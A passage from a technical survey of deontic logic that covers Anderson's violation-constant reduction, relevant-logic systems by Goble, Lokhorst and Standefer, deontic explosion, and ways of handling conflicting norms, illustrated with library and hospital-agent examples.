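With material implication, OA is ¬A ⊃ V, which is equivalent to A ∨ V. What is obligatory then depends on whether there is a violation anywhere:

- If V is true, A ∨ V is true for every A. The formula V ⊃ (¬A ⊃ V) is an instance of the paradox A ⊃ (B ⊃ A). As soon as Ann's book is late, Bob ought to burn down the library, and he also ought not to.
- If V is false, A ∨ V has the same truth value as A. Whatever happens is obligatory, and nothing else is.

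Adding axiom D does not help. A tautology is obligatory on this definition, so by D its negation, a contradiction, is not obligatory. Under the definition, "a contradiction is obligatory" means "a contradiction or V", which is equivalent to V, so D implies ¬V. Since OA is equivalent to A ∨ V, OA ≡ A is then a theorem, as in Mally's system.

Strict implication avoids both results. It defines OA as □(¬A ⊃ V), where □ means "necessarily", so ¬A ⊃ V has to be true in every possible world. Ann's late book makes V true in the actual world, but there is a possible world in which Bob leaves the library standing and nobody breaks a rule, so he has no duty to burn it down. The definition also yields the principles of SDL. K and necessitation for O follow from the same principles for □, and D follows if V is false in some possible world.

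However, an impossible proposition still strictly implies everything, so it is obligatory that 2 + 2 = 4. And everything strictly implies a necessary proposition, so if V is necessary, everything is obligatory. Whether V can be necessary depends on what □ means. If it means "it is settled, given what has happened so far", then once Ann has missed the deadline for her book, the violation is settled and Bob's duty to burn down the library returns. Determinism has a similar effect. If every truth is necessary, □ makes no difference, and OA again amounts to A ∨ V. Logical necessity avoids these problems but is too strict for the library, since it is logically possible for a library to have no time limit.

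The 1967 version defines OA as ¬A → V, where → is relevant implication in the logic R. The formula V → (¬A → V) is not a theorem of R, so OA cannot be derived from V. The three-valued table RM3 confirms this. If V is 0 and A is −1, then V holds, but ¬A → V has the value of 1 → 0, which is −1.

Under relevant implication, the definition keeps only one half of the equivalence between OA and A when there is no violation. ¬V → (OA → A) is a theorem, as it should be, since if nobody has broken a rule and Ann ought to return her book, she returns it. The other half, ¬V → (A → OA), is not a theorem, and it fails in RM3 when V is −1 and A is 0. So if Bob borrows a novel in a library without violations, it does not follow that he ought to have borrowed it. Logical truths are not automatically obligatory either, because ¬(p ∨ ¬p) → V is not a theorem.

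Anderson made the change partly because a definition of "ought" that uses "if" needs the relevance that he and Belnap demanded of every implication. He gave a more specific reason in a 1968 paper, in a passage about chess that Lokhorst (2008) quotes in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*. Anderson considers the claim that a certain opening position guarantees that nobody has broken the rules, and writes that "no one supposes that this is a logical guarantee, or even an empirical one". The guarantee comes from the rules of chess. Strict implication is a poor fit for such a link because it requires the second half to follow necessarily from the first.

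By contraposition, ¬A → V is equivalent to ¬V → A. Later logicians mostly write e for ¬V and define OA as e → A, where e is "the good thing". The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger used a positive constant of this kind in 1957 and read it as "what morality requires".

### Obligation without the constant

A designer who writes norms with O needs to know which principles about O the definition implies. Lou Goble answered this question in *The Andersonian Reduction and Relevant Deontic Logic* (2001). He added six principles to R: K, aggregation, inheritance, and three that have no counterpart in SDL. In his 2006 paper on Anderson's logic, Lokhorst showed that two of those three are enough, because the other four follow from them:

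(a) O(OA → A)

(b) (A → B) → (OA → OB)

By (a), it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled. By (b), whatever an obligatory state of affairs implies is obligatory too, even if the implication is not a theorem. These axioms are also part of the relevant version of Mally's system.

Replacing every OA by e → A shows where the principles come from. Each is a law of R in which e happens to be one of the propositions:

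| Principle | Written with e | Law of R |
|---|---|---|
| (A → B) → (OA → OB) | (A → B) → ((e → A) → (e → B)) | Prefixing |
| (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) | ((e → A) ∧ (e → B)) → (e → (A ∧ B)) | Introduction of "and" |
| O(OA → A) | e → ((e → A) → A) | Self-implication and permutation |
| O(A → B) ↔ (A → OB) | (e → (A → B)) ↔ (A → (e → B)) | Permutation |
| OOA → OA | (e → (e → A)) → (e → A) | Contraction |

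Mally's M3, the equivalence of O(A → B) and A → OB, is the most important of these for rulebooks. It holds because permutation lets e and A swap places.

The formula A → OPA, "if A is the case, it ought to be permitted", takes a few more steps. In terms of e, PA is ¬(e → ¬A).

1. (e → ¬A) → (e → ¬A), by self-implication.
2. e → ((e → ¬A) → ¬A), by permutation.
3. e → (A → ¬(e → ¬A)), by contraposition inside the brackets.
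4. A → (e → ¬(e → ¬A)), by permutation. This is A → OPA.

Showing that (a) and (b) leave nothing out is harder. Goble's proof for his six principles used the three-place models of R. In 2008 Lokhorst gave a shorter proof that uses only the axioms. Suppose a proof uses V to derive a formula that does not contain V. No single V-free formula can replace V in every proof, but each proof has one that works. Let t be the conjunction of p → p, q → q and so on, for all the variables in the proof. If V is replaced throughout by O¬t, "it is obligatory that some proposition does not imply itself", every step remains provable from R, (a) and (b), so the formula can be proved without V.

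Deriving aggregation from (a) and (b) requires negation. The logician John Slaney found the proof, which uses A → OPA as an intermediate step. The program MaGIC shows that (a) and (b) do not imply aggregation in the part of R without negation, so aggregation has to be a separate axiom there.

The table also shows what would change with a weaker base logic. RW lacks contraction, so under Anderson's definition it loses OOA → OA. It also loses K, because (e → (A → B)) → ((e → A) → (e → B)) uses e twice. But it keeps everything that depends only on prefixing, permutation and contraposition, including A → OPA and the equivalence of O(A → B) and A → OB.

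### What e means

Philosophers have read the constant in many ways. Lokhorst's list includes "the law", "optimality or admissibility", "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and "the content of an (unspecified) moral code", which he attributes to Smiley's *Relative necessity* (1963). He thinks most of these readings sound like poetry rather than logic.

His own answer uses propositional quantifiers, which make it possible to generalise over propositions: ∀p means "for every proposition p". If one adds them to R with their usual axioms, this is a theorem:

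e ↔ ∀p(Op → p)

So e is equivalent to "every obligation is fulfilled". The proof from left to right starts from e → (OA → A), which holds for any A and therefore for all propositions at once. From right to left:

1. Suppose ∀p(Op → p).
2. Since this covers every proposition, it covers e, so Oe → e.
3. Oe is e → e, which is a theorem.
4. Therefore e.

Lokhorst also proves the reverse. If one starts with O and axioms (a) and (b), and defines e as ∀p(Op → p), then OA ↔ (e → A) is a theorem, so either O or e can be taken as basic.

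These results answer the complaint that V is a mysterious addition, such as a punishment that may never come. They also show that Anderson's definition does not explain what an obligation is. "Ann ought to return her book" now means "if every obligation is fulfilled, Ann returns her book", which nobody can understand without already understanding obligation. The definition is still useful for working out which principles belong together.

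A single violation constant is also rather coarse for an information system. In R, OA and ¬A together imply V, so a database can derive from Ann's duty and her failure that there is a violation, but V does not identify Ann. Each of the library's violation atoms belongs to a particular borrower and book, and a fine can depend on them.

### The axiom of avoidance

The definition does not by itself imply D. Anderson considered adding what he called the axiom of avoidance:

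¬(e → ¬e)

In words, the fulfilment of every obligation does not imply that some obligation is unfulfilled. Written with V, the axiom is ¬(¬V → V). Given Anderson's definition, it is equivalent to D in its relevant form, OA → ¬O¬A. From avoidance to D:

1. O¬A is e → ¬A, which is equivalent to A → ¬e.
2. OA → (O¬A → (e → ¬e)), since e implies A and A implies ¬e.
3. OA → (¬(e → ¬e) → ¬O¬A), by contraposition.
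4. By permutation and the axiom of avoidance, OA → ¬O¬A.

In the other direction, let A be e. Then D gives Oe → ¬O¬e. Because Oe is a theorem, so is ¬O¬e, which is the axiom of avoidance.

On a classical base, the axiom would be unacceptable for the same reason as Mally's M5: ¬(e ⊃ ¬e) implies e, so every obligation would be fulfilled by logic alone. This inference is invalid in R, as a small model that Standefer uses for another purpose shows. The model has three points, 0, a and b. Only 0 is normal, 0 is its own partner, and a and b are each other's partners. Let e be true at a and b but not at 0. Since e is true at b, e but not ¬e is true at a. The relation links 0 and a to a, so e → ¬e is not true at 0. Since 0 is its own partner, the axiom of avoidance is true there, although e is not.

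### Permitted and safe

PA, written with V, is ¬(A → V), which means that A does not guarantee a violation. In the 1968 paper Anderson also studied a stronger notion, "it is safe that A", which he defined as A → ¬V, meaning that A guarantees there is no violation. He called the resulting theory *eubouliatic* logic, a logic of prudence, and illustrated it with the twenty permitted opening moves in chess. He thought that a position with one white knight at KR3 and every other piece on its starting square is safe, because the rules allow the move that leads to it.

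Lokhorst objects that this position does not guarantee that the rules have been kept. If someone also puts a couple of spare kings on the board, the knight is still at KR3, but the players have broken the rules. Under the definition, whatever is safe remains safe in combination with anything else, because A ∧ B implies A, so if A implies ¬V, so does A ∧ B. In Lokhorst's other example, if it is safe that John drinks a glass of water, it is safe that he drinks it and detonates a bomb. Relevant implication does not avoid this problem, since (A ∧ B) → A is a theorem of R. A hospital that used this definition to declare it safe to send an encrypted file would also have declared it safe to send the file and publish the key.

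Lokhorst showed that two axioms are enough for this logic too. With S for "it is safe that", they are (A → B) → (SB → SA) and A → SSA. He proposes to define safety instead as ¬(A → V), which is the same as permission. The bomb no longer counts as safe, but an act that makes a violation likely without guaranteeing it is still permitted. Lokhorst does not claim to have captured the ordinary notion of safety, and he notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has eleven senses of the word, several of which involve causes, probabilities or knowledge.

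### Objections to the relevant definition

Anderson's relevant logic has theorems that few people would accept. Lokhorst lists three critics: Robert McArthur in the *Notre Dame Journal of Formal Logic* (1981), Edwin Mares in *Theoria* (1992), and Goble in 2001. Between them they object to axiom (b), to A → OPA, and to both directions of the equivalence between O(A → B) and A → OB.

The worst of these formulas is A → OPA. By this formula, if John's medical record has leaked, the leak ought to be permitted. Lokhorst's example is that if there is slavery, it is forbidden to forbid slavery. A occurs on both sides of the arrow, so the formula passes the variable-sharing test, and requiring relevance does not exclude it.

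Axiom (b) fails because some implications are true only by accident. Suppose a hospital's software agent ought to send John his test results, and somebody has set up the mail server to copy John's employer on everything he receives. If the agent sends the results, the employer will have them, so by (b) it is obligatory that the employer has them. Requiring the implication to be relevant does not help, because the connection is as real as the one between jail and death in the sick thief's case.

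As an example of the theorem O(A → B) → (A → OB), suppose a library has the norm that if someone borrows a book, that person is a member. Bob, whom the library has banned for life, borrows a novel. The theorem implies that Bob ought to be a member, but the library doesn't want to readmit him and would like the novel back. Its norm rules out borrowing without membership, but doesn't specify whether to avoid this by not borrowing or by being a member.

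Given (b), the more innocent-looking converse, (A → OB) → O(A → B), is equivalent to (a), and so is A → OPA. Lokhorst proves that adding any one of these three formulas to R and (b) gives the whole system. He finds O(OA → A) intuitively acceptable and A → OPA unacceptable. Since (b) leads from the first to the second, he concludes in 2008 that (b) must be rejected.

There is another bad result if one also accepts the axiom of avoidance:

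1. ¬A → OP¬A is an instance of A → OPA.
2. P¬A is equivalent to ¬OA, so ¬A → O¬OA.
3. By contraposition, POA → A.
4. By D, OOA → POA.
5. Therefore OOA → A.

If it ought to be obligatory for hospitals to encrypt their records, then in this system it follows that they do encrypt them. Step 3, which Lokhorst proves, is a problem even without D, because it implies that the records are encrypted if it is permissible for encryption to be obligatory. So although OA → A is not a theorem, the system still lets us derive facts from norms when one obligation is about another.

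The formula OOA → OA is less clearly wrong, and Lokhorst does not report it as contested. Still, someone who campaigns for a legal duty to encrypt thinks that encryption ought to be obligatory but isn't. The formula may be acceptable if every O expresses the same moral standard, but it fails if the first O is moral and the others are legal.

### Putting necessity back

Mares and Goble repaired the definition by combining Anderson's two versions. They kept relevant implication, added a necessity operator, and defined

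OA = □(e → A)

The implication now has to be both relevant and necessary. In general the four contested formulas are no longer theorems, and one small model is enough to show it. In this model a hospital's record has leaked and nobody has sent a notice. Let c be "the record is confidential" and n "the agent sends a breach notice". There are two worlds:

| World | c | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | false | false | false |
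| u | true | false | true |

Read → as ⊃ and □A as "A is true at both worlds". All the axioms of the repaired systems are true under this reading, and the rules lead only from formulas true at both worlds to others that are. So a formula that is false at w cannot be a theorem. OA is true exactly when A is true at u, because u is the only world where e is true, and PA is true in the same cases. The four formulas all fail at w:

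| Formula | Choice of A and B | At w |
|---|---|---|
| (A → B) → (OA → OB) | A = c, B = n | c ⊃ n and Oc are true, On is false |
| A → OPA | A = ¬c | ¬c is true, OP¬c is false |
| O(A → B) → (A → OB) | A = ¬c, B = n | O(¬c ⊃ n) and ¬c are true, On is false |
| (A → OB) → O(A → B) | A = c, B = n | c ⊃ On is true, O(c ⊃ n) is false |

Given the usual principles for □, aggregation, inheritance, K, O(OA → A) and OOA → OA are still theorems. The weaker □(A → B) → (OA → OB) replaces (b), and it does not apply to accidental facts about the mail server. Lokhorst shows that e ↔ ∀p(Op → p) also remains provable if whatever is necessary is true and every theorem is necessary. A stronger modal logic, a relevant version of S4, also allows the reverse definition, of e in terms of O. D now requires only ¬□(e → ¬e), which is weaker than the axiom of avoidance.

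The repair leaves open what □ means, which is harder to settle than the formal work suggests. If □ is too strict to cover the library's loan period, Ann has no duty to return her book. If it is loose enough to include physical necessity, the mail server's behaviour might count as necessary, and John's employer would again be entitled to the test results. The natural reading is "the rules guarantee that", which fits Anderson's remark about chess, but then a logic of □ has to be a logic of rules, and S4 has consequences that need defending. In S4, OA implies □OA, so if Ann ought to return her book within three weeks, the rules guarantee that she ought to. That is fine if the rules are fixed, but less convincing if a librarian can extend a loan at will.

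Another approach drops the definition and starts from principles about O. In 2008 Lokhorst suggested replacing (b) with inheritance, which applies only if A → B is a theorem. Standefer takes O as basic because logicians have already explored Anderson's approach more thoroughly in relevant logic. His minimal systems lack K, but Anderson's definition over R implies it, with or without □, because R has contraction.

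One could also keep the 1967 definition and weaken the logic under it. RW is still too strong, as it retains all four contested formulas. The basic system B has prefixing only as a rule and lacks permutation, so none of the four is a theorem of B with OA defined as e → A. Aggregation and inheritance remain, but B also loses O(OA → A) and the proof that e means that every obligation is fulfilled.

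## Conflicting obligations

Two departments of a hospital have each given the hospital's software agent a rule about John's file. Under the first rule, the agent ought to disclose the file to John's new clinic, and under the second, it ought not to. If p is "the agent discloses the file to the clinic", the norm set contains both Op and O¬p.

Goble, in the handbook chapter *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, defines a normative conflict more broadly, as a situation in which an agent ought to do several things and can do each of them but not all. In his example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of an important committee meeting. Some conflicts only appear when there are three obligations. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, describe a man who has promised each of two friends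 an invitation to his birthday party and has promised his girlfriend not to invite both. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three.

Lawmakers often leave conflicts between norms in place instead of correcting the rulebook. In *The Varieties of Permission*, Sven Ove Hansson compares norms with beliefs. Someone who thinks that La Paz is the capital of Bolivia, and then hears that it is Sucre, normally settles the question at once. But if a parliament adds a right not to suffer discrimination to a legal code that lets employers hire and fire as they please, both norms stay in force, and people deal with each clash when it arises. A machine that applies such a code has to reason from conflicting norms.

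### Deontic explosion

Let q be "the agent deletes every file in the hospital". In SDL, the conflict over John's file makes q obligatory:

1. Op and O¬p, by the two rules.
2. O(p ∧ ¬p), from step 1 by aggregation.
3. (p ∧ ¬p) ⊃ q is a tautology.
4. O(p ∧ ¬p) ⊃ Oq, from step 3 by inheritance.
5. Oq, from steps 2 and 4.

Any other proposition could take the place of q, so everything is obligatory, a result called deontic explosion. The derivation does not use axiom D, so the logician E. J. Lemmon's 1962 proposal does not prevent the explosion. Lemmon gave up D and the principle that what is obligatory is possible, but kept aggregation and inheritance. His system can consistently contain both rules about John's file, but the agent is then also obliged to delete everything.

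Relevant implication stops the derivation at step 3, because (p ∧ ¬p) → q is not a theorem of R. There might be some other proof of Oq, so ruling it out takes a model. Anderson's definition of OA as e → A makes this easy, since the three-valued table RM3 then gives every formula a value. Let e and p have the value 0, and q the value −1:

| Formula | Written with e | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
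| Op | e → p | 0 → 0 = 0 | holds |
| O¬p | e → ¬p | 0 → 0 = 0 | holds |
| Axiom of avoidance | ¬(e → ¬e) | ¬0 = 0 | holds |
| Oq | e → q | 0 → −1 = −1 | fails |

A proof in R cannot lead from formulas that hold in RM3 to one that fails there. Oq therefore does not follow from the two rules, even with the axiom of avoidance, Anderson's version of D.

The conflict has one sensible consequence in Anderson's system. Op is e → p, and O¬p is e → ¬p, which is equivalent to p → ¬e. Together they give e → ¬e, which in R implies ¬e, "there is a violation". We can therefore infer that the agent will break a rule, but not which one. The step from e → ¬e to ¬e uses contraction, so it fails in RW.

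### Goble's four systems

Goble's *Deontic Logic with Relevance* (1999) does without the constant e and adds O to R as a basic operator. Standefer sets out the four resulting systems as follows, with → for ⊃ in each principle:

| Principle | OR.1 | OR.2 | DR.1 | DR.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aggregation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inheritance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
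| Necessitation | no | yes | no | yes |
| Axiom D | no | no | yes | yes |

Goble preferred the two OR systems, which lack D. He regarded D as a claim that norms are consistent, and thought it obvious that many bodies of norms are inconsistent and that people's obligations can conflict. A classical logician cannot easily accommodate such conflicts by dropping D, because they lead to explosion even without it. D therefore seems unavoidable, and the classical logician has to explain the apparent conflicts away. Goble argued that one can drop D if the logic is based on relevant implication.

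Standefer agrees that the OR systems avoid explosion but denies that this requires giving up D. In DR.2, the two rules about John's file imply ¬Op by D, so any theory that contains both rules is inconsistent, but it need not be trivial. The RM3 model above shows this. When e is 0, OA always has the same value as A, so D has the value of A → ¬¬A, and K has the value of (A → B) → (A → B). Aggregation, inheritance and necessitation also hold, so the model satisfies all of DR.2 together with Op and O¬p, but not Oq.

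Standefer keeps D for two reasons. Some logicians think that D is what makes a logic deontic, and it seems right that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

Both kinds of system block explosion, so the choice between them depends on what else D adds. With D, the agent's theory contains Op, O¬p, Pp and P¬p, so disclosing the file is required, forbidden and permitted, and so is withholding it. The contradiction between Op and ¬Op could serve as a warning, but a program can detect the conflict just as well by searching for Op and O¬p. If O means "the rules require that", ¬Op is also false, because one of the rules does require disclosure. Goble's OR systems are better for this reading. D is more plausible if O means what the agent ought to do all things considered, since a contradiction then indicates that the deliberation is incomplete.

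### Standefer's minimal system

Standefer proposes a smaller system, L.D, where L can be any relevant logic no stronger than R. It adds only aggregation, inheritance and D to L. The system is called B.D when L is the basic logic B, and R.D when L is R.

The models of L.D are the three-place models of relevant logic with a further relation that links each point to its ideal points. OA is true at a point if and only if A is true at all of its ideal points. Aggregation then holds because, if A and B are each true at every ideal point, so is A ∧ B. Inheritance holds because, if A → B is valid, B is true at every point where A is.

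D needs a condition that involves the Routley star, which gives every point x a partner x*. Each point x must have an ideal point y such that y* is ideal for x*. This is how the condition validates D, in the form O¬A → ¬OA:

1. Suppose O¬A is true at x. Then ¬A is true at y, so A is not true at y*.
2. Since y* is ideal for x*, OA is not true at x*.
3. Therefore ¬OA is true at x.

In SDL, D holds as long as every world has an ideal world, but that condition is not enough here. Suppose x is its own partner, which makes it consistent and complete. Let its only ideal point be a database that contains both p and ¬p. Then Op and O¬p are true at x, but ¬Op is not, so D fails. The example also shows why the difference between Goble and Standefer matters. A consistent world can contain conflicting duties unless D is adopted, which limits such conflicts to points that are themselves inconsistent.

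K and necessitation each require a further condition on the models. Necessitation requires every ideal point of a normal point to be normal. Standefer sees no reason to require this of a minimal system, given that many deontic logicians reject the rule. He also finds no compelling argument for K in Goble's paper. He sees an argument against K in Chisholm's set of norms about a broken duty, because the set can stay consistent without K if the base logic is weak enough.

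The weak base logic is essential. Over R, dropping K changes less than one might expect:

1. (A ∧ (A → B)) → B is a theorem of R.
2. By inheritance, O(A ∧ (A → B)) → OB.
3. By aggregation, (OA ∧ O(A → B)) → OB.

So in R.D, an obligation to bring about A and an obligation that A → B still imply an obligation to bring about B. This inference fails in RW.D and B.D because the formula in step 1 is not a theorem of RW or B.

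### One set of ideal points is too few

KD45 is a well-known strengthening of SDL that adds the axioms OA ⊃ OOA and ¬OA ⊃ O¬OA. Under these axioms, whatever is obligatory ought to be obligatory, and whatever is not obligatory ought not to be obligatory. KD45 has simple models, in which every world has the same set of ideal worlds, and OA is true if A is true throughout that set.

Standefer shows that the same simplification makes irrelevant implications valid. With one fixed set of ideal points, OA is true either at every point or at none. Suppose Op and ¬Op are both true at x. Since Op is true at x, it is true at every point, including x*. But ¬Op is true at x only if Op is not true at x*. No point can therefore make both true, so (Op ∧ ¬Op) → q is valid, although its antecedent and consequent share no variable. Such a model allows contradictory entries about John's address but not about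 what the agent ought to do. If D is also valid, a single conflict again makes the whole theory trivial.

Giving each point its own set of ideal points restores variable sharing, but KD45 then has several relevant counterparts. With B as the base logic, adding the two axioms gives B.D45, while requiring the ideal points to be related as they are in ordinary KD45 models gives B.IW ("ideal worlds"). B.CIW adds a condition that coordinates the ideal points of a point x with those of x*.

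| Principle | B.D | B.D45 | B.IW | B.CIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, inheritance and D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OA → OOA | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬OA → O¬OA | no | yes | no | yes |
| O(A ∨ OB) → (OA ∨ OB) | no | no | yes | yes |
| O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ PB) | no | no | no | yes |

B.D45 and B.IW each have a theorem that the other lacks, though classically the two constructions give the same logic. Standefer suggests B.CIW as a natural strong system but grants that one might question the importance of its distinctive principle, shown in the last row. By that principle, if the agent must encrypt or delete a file, then either it must encrypt the file or it may delete it. All these principles hold in the RM3 model with e = 0, so none of them reintroduces explosion.

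### Does "ought" imply "can"?

With ◇ for "it is possible that", the principle that ought implies can is OA → ◇A. Richard Routley and Val Plumwood, who had earlier published as Val Routley, argued against it in a joint paper of the 1980s. Hyde (2023), in *Val (Routley) Plumwood*, traces the paper to a talk Plumwood gave in 1975. One of their cases is about whether to return a gun to its owner. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

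1. Some moral dilemmas are real, so for some p both Op and O¬p are true.
2. A real dilemma does not involve a contradiction.
3. By aggregation, the dilemma implies O(p ∧ ¬p).
4. It is impossible both to do something and not to do it: ¬◇(p ∧ ¬p).
5. If ought implies can, O(p ∧ ¬p) implies ◇(p ∧ ¬p), which contradicts step 4.
6. By step 2, it is therefore false that ought implies can.

Routley and Plumwood also reject D, which leads from a dilemma to a contradiction even more directly. Because they accept dilemmas, aggregation and inheritance but deny that everything is obligatory, they conclude that deontic logic needs a relevant base. Their minimal logic, MD, extends the relevant logic B.

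Standefer first replies that "ought implies can" is the wrong principle to blame, since D produces a contradiction without it. This has little force against people who also reject D. His second, better reply is that without D, the argument also needs aggregation and the assumption in step 4, which is not automatically valid in his models. Someone who wants dilemmas without contradictions could keep "ought implies can" and give up aggregation.

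His main answer is that a contradiction causes few problems in a relevant logic. Suppose p is obligatory (Op) but impossible. Then, by "ought implies can", p is not obligatory. But Op remains in the theory, so the agent still has the obligation.

This answer depends on the meaning of ◇. If ◇A means that A is true at some point of the model, ◇A has the same truth value at every point. No point can make both ◇A and ¬◇A true, as with a fixed set of ideal points, so a contradiction about what is possible implies everything. Standefer therefore gives each point its own set of possible points. "Ought implies can" then needs a separate condition, for instance that at least one of a point's ideal points is possible from it.

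Standefer shows that a relevant logician can accept "ought implies can", but gives little reason to include it in a logic of rulebooks. The hospital's rules do require something impossible, so a system that infers otherwise is mistaken, even if the mistake doesn't spread to unrelated conclusions. The principle is easier to defend for blame, or for what the agent ought to do all things considered.

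### What a relevant base costs

Relevant logics also block some inferences that look valid. In the best-known example, from the philosopher John Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight in the army, so he ought to perform alternative service. If f stands for "Smith fights" and s for "Smith serves", the inference goes from O(f ∨ s) and O¬f to Os. It fails in every relevant system described here, even though the premises do not conflict. In the RM3 model with e = 0, if f is 0 and s is −1, both premises have the value 0 and hold, but Os has the value −1 and does not.

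Given inheritance, the inference has to fail, because otherwise explosion would return by another route:

1. Op and O¬p, by the two rules about John's file.
2. O(p ∨ q), from Op by inheritance.
3. Oq, from O(p ∨ q) and O¬p, as in Smith's case.

This argument repeats, inside O, the medieval argument that a contradiction implies anything. Read's distinction between two senses of "or" offers a reply. If "Smith fights or serves" means that he serves if he does not fight, the first premise is O(¬f → s). Together with O¬f, this premise implies Os in R.D and in all of Goble's systems. It does not in B.D and RW.D, because this is the inference that Standefer wants to avoid in Chisholm's set. A designer who uses one of these two weak systems to keep Chisholm's set consistent therefore cannot rely on Read's reply in Smith's case.

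Paraconsistent logics in which a proposition may be both true and false, such as Graham Priest's, allow a different defence. On this view, people who accept the inference about Smith silently assume that "Smith fights" is not both true and false in the situations that ought to obtain. Goble's handbook chapter shows that a language able to express this assumption can also define a stronger negation, ∼A, which means that A is not true at all. Op and O∼p then make everything obligatory, because no situation satisfies both p and ∼p. Priest's supporters would have to argue that conflicts of this kind never occur. That is hard to believe of John's file, since the department that banned disclosure presumably meant that the file should not be disclosed at all. R has no such negation, and its defenders can refuse to add one, but then they cannot use this defence.

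The other drawback is practical. A theory over R can contain both Op and O¬p without absurd consequences, but the logic provides no basis for choosing between them. The agent must still either disclose the file or not, so it needs a reason from outside the logic.

### Classical logics that allow conflicts

Many logicians would rather keep classical logic and change the principles about O. *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (Goble, 2009) examines several proposed logics that allow conflicts, finds that none meets all three of Goble's criteria, and introduces one that does. In the handbook chapter, Goble requires that conflicts be consistent, that they not cause explosion or anything like it, and that the logic account for inferences such as the one about Smith. Meeting either of the last two requirements makes the other harder to meet.

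Dropping aggregation, together with D, gives a logic that Goble calls P. It keeps inheritance, makes every tautology obligatory and makes no contradiction obligatory. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, interprets it by ranking worlds as better or worse. OA is true if there is a world where A is true and A is also true at every world that is at least as good. Suppose the agent discloses the file in world u and withholds it in world v, and no file disappears in either. If neither world is at least as good as the other, then:

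- Op is true, because p is true at u and no other world is as good as u.
- O¬p is true, because ¬p is true at v and no other world is as good as v.
- O(p ∧ ¬p) and Oq are false, because p ∧ ¬p and q are true at neither world.

If u were at least as good as v, O¬p would be false and the conflict would disappear. Goble proves that the logic is exactly SDL when every ranking is reflexive, transitive and complete (any two worlds are comparable). Conflicts in P thus come from standards under which some worlds are incomparable.

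P avoids explosion but cannot deal with Smith, because his conclusion follows classically only after one has combined the two obligations. A natural compromise allows aggregation when the two obligations are compatible. But explosion then returns in a slightly weaker form:

1. O(¬p ∨ q), from O¬p by inheritance.
2. p and ¬p ∨ q are compatible, so O(p ∧ (¬p ∨ q)).
3. Oq, by inheritance.

The agent can disclose John's file and also delete all the others, so it is obliged to delete the others. Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan block this derivation by requiring that one combine compatible obligations before drawing consequences from them. Smith's conclusion still follows under this rule, but the derivation above violates it. Goble objects that the premises and the conclusion then need two different operators for "ought", and that what follows from a set of statements should not depend on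 the order in which someone reasons.

Goble's DPM logics restrict inheritance instead. An obligation to do A passes to its consequences only if A is permitted, meaning there is no obligation not to do A. In the simplest version, DPM.1, the conflict over John's file still gives O(p ∧ ¬p), but a contradiction is never permitted, so nothing further follows from that obligation. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, object that users have to add the permissions by hand. To derive Smith's duty to serve, a user must first state that serving without fighting is permitted. In a long rulebook, the user may not notice that the rules imply the opposite obligation, and adding the permission then makes the theory trivial.

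One proposal is an adaptive logic, which assumes that obligations are free of conflict until the premises show otherwise. A norm set without conflicts therefore has exactly the same consequences as in SDL. Meheus and colleagues apply the same idea to aggregation. This handles the Smith argument well, but conclusions are provisional, since further reasoning may reveal a conflict and force the user to withdraw some of them.

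The handbook chapter also proposes a "basic deontic logic" (BDL). It validates aggregation, the inference about Smith, and the inference from O(A ∧ B) to OA. But OA does not imply O(A ∨ B), and a formula inside O can be replaced only by a very close equivalent, such as B ∧ A for A ∧ B. BDL passes all of Goble's tests, although he admits that it looks ad hoc and has no models so far.

BDL is closer to relevant logic than its classical base suggests. Goble proves that in BDL, an obligation derived from other obligations contains only variables that appear in them, which is a stricter requirement than variable sharing. BDL in effect blocks the medieval argument by giving up addition inside O, whereas R blocks it by giving up disjunctive syllogism.

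| Logic | What it gives up | Does a conflict cause explosion? | Does Smith have to serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL without D | D | yes | yes |
| P | D, aggregation | no | no |
| P with aggregation of compatible duties | D, the rest of aggregation | yes, in a weaker form | yes |
| DPM.1 | D, inheritance from conflicting duties | no | only with an added permission |
| Adaptive DPM.1 | the same, but only where conflicts appear | no | yes |
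| BDL | D, the step from OA to O(A ∨ B) | no | yes |
| R.D | disjunctive syllogism, K, necessitation | no | only if "or" means "if not" |

On these two tests, R.D does worse than the adaptive logic and BDL, but it has an advantage when an obligation conflicts with a permission. In an example from Meheus and colleagues, Yilmaz's religion forbids him to drink alcohol, but the law of his country permits it. If a is "Yilmaz drinks alcohol", the norms are O¬a and Pa. Since Pa is defined as ¬O¬a, these norms contradict each other, which makes the theory trivial in all the classical logics in the table. Meheus and colleagues avoid the problem with two operators, one for what at least one normative system requires and one for what all of them require. In R.D, a single O is enough to keep the theory from becoming trivial, though two operators describe Yilmaz's situation more accurately.

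### Ranking the norms

The agent needs a priority order for the rules to decide what to do about John's file. Legal systems often rank laws by the authority that made them or by date. Moral philosophers, following W. D. Ross, distinguish prima facie obligations, which can conflict, from what a person ought to do all things considered.

The simplest way to derive all-things-considered obligations from prima facie ones is to keep each prima facie obligation that outweighs all its competitors. Goble shows that this can still leave conflicts. In the birthday party example, any two of the three promises are compatible, so if only incompatible pairs count as competitors, none of the promises has a competitor. All three therefore remain obligations, although nobody can fulfil them all.

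A better method starts from the list of norms and considers the largest selections from it that one can satisfy together. Something is obligatory if every such selection requires it. Smith's two norms are compatible, so the only largest selection contains both, and he has to serve. If a rescuer can save either of two drowning twins but not both, one selection requires saving the first and the other requires saving the second. Both require saving at least one twin, so the rescuer must do that, which is the right answer. If something were obligatory whenever at least one selection required it, conflicts would remain, and Goble shows that the statements about O would then have the same logic as P.

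Without a ranking, however, the method gives no guidance on John's file. One selection requires disclosing it and the other requires withholding it, so the method implies only that the agent ought to disclose it or not disclose it, which any action satisfies. If the duty to disclose comes from a statute and the ban only from a departmental policy, ranking the norms by authority resolves the conflict in favour of disclosure. As Hansson points out, a defeated norm in a legal system stays in force and may prevail in another case, so the designer should not delete the ban from the norm set.

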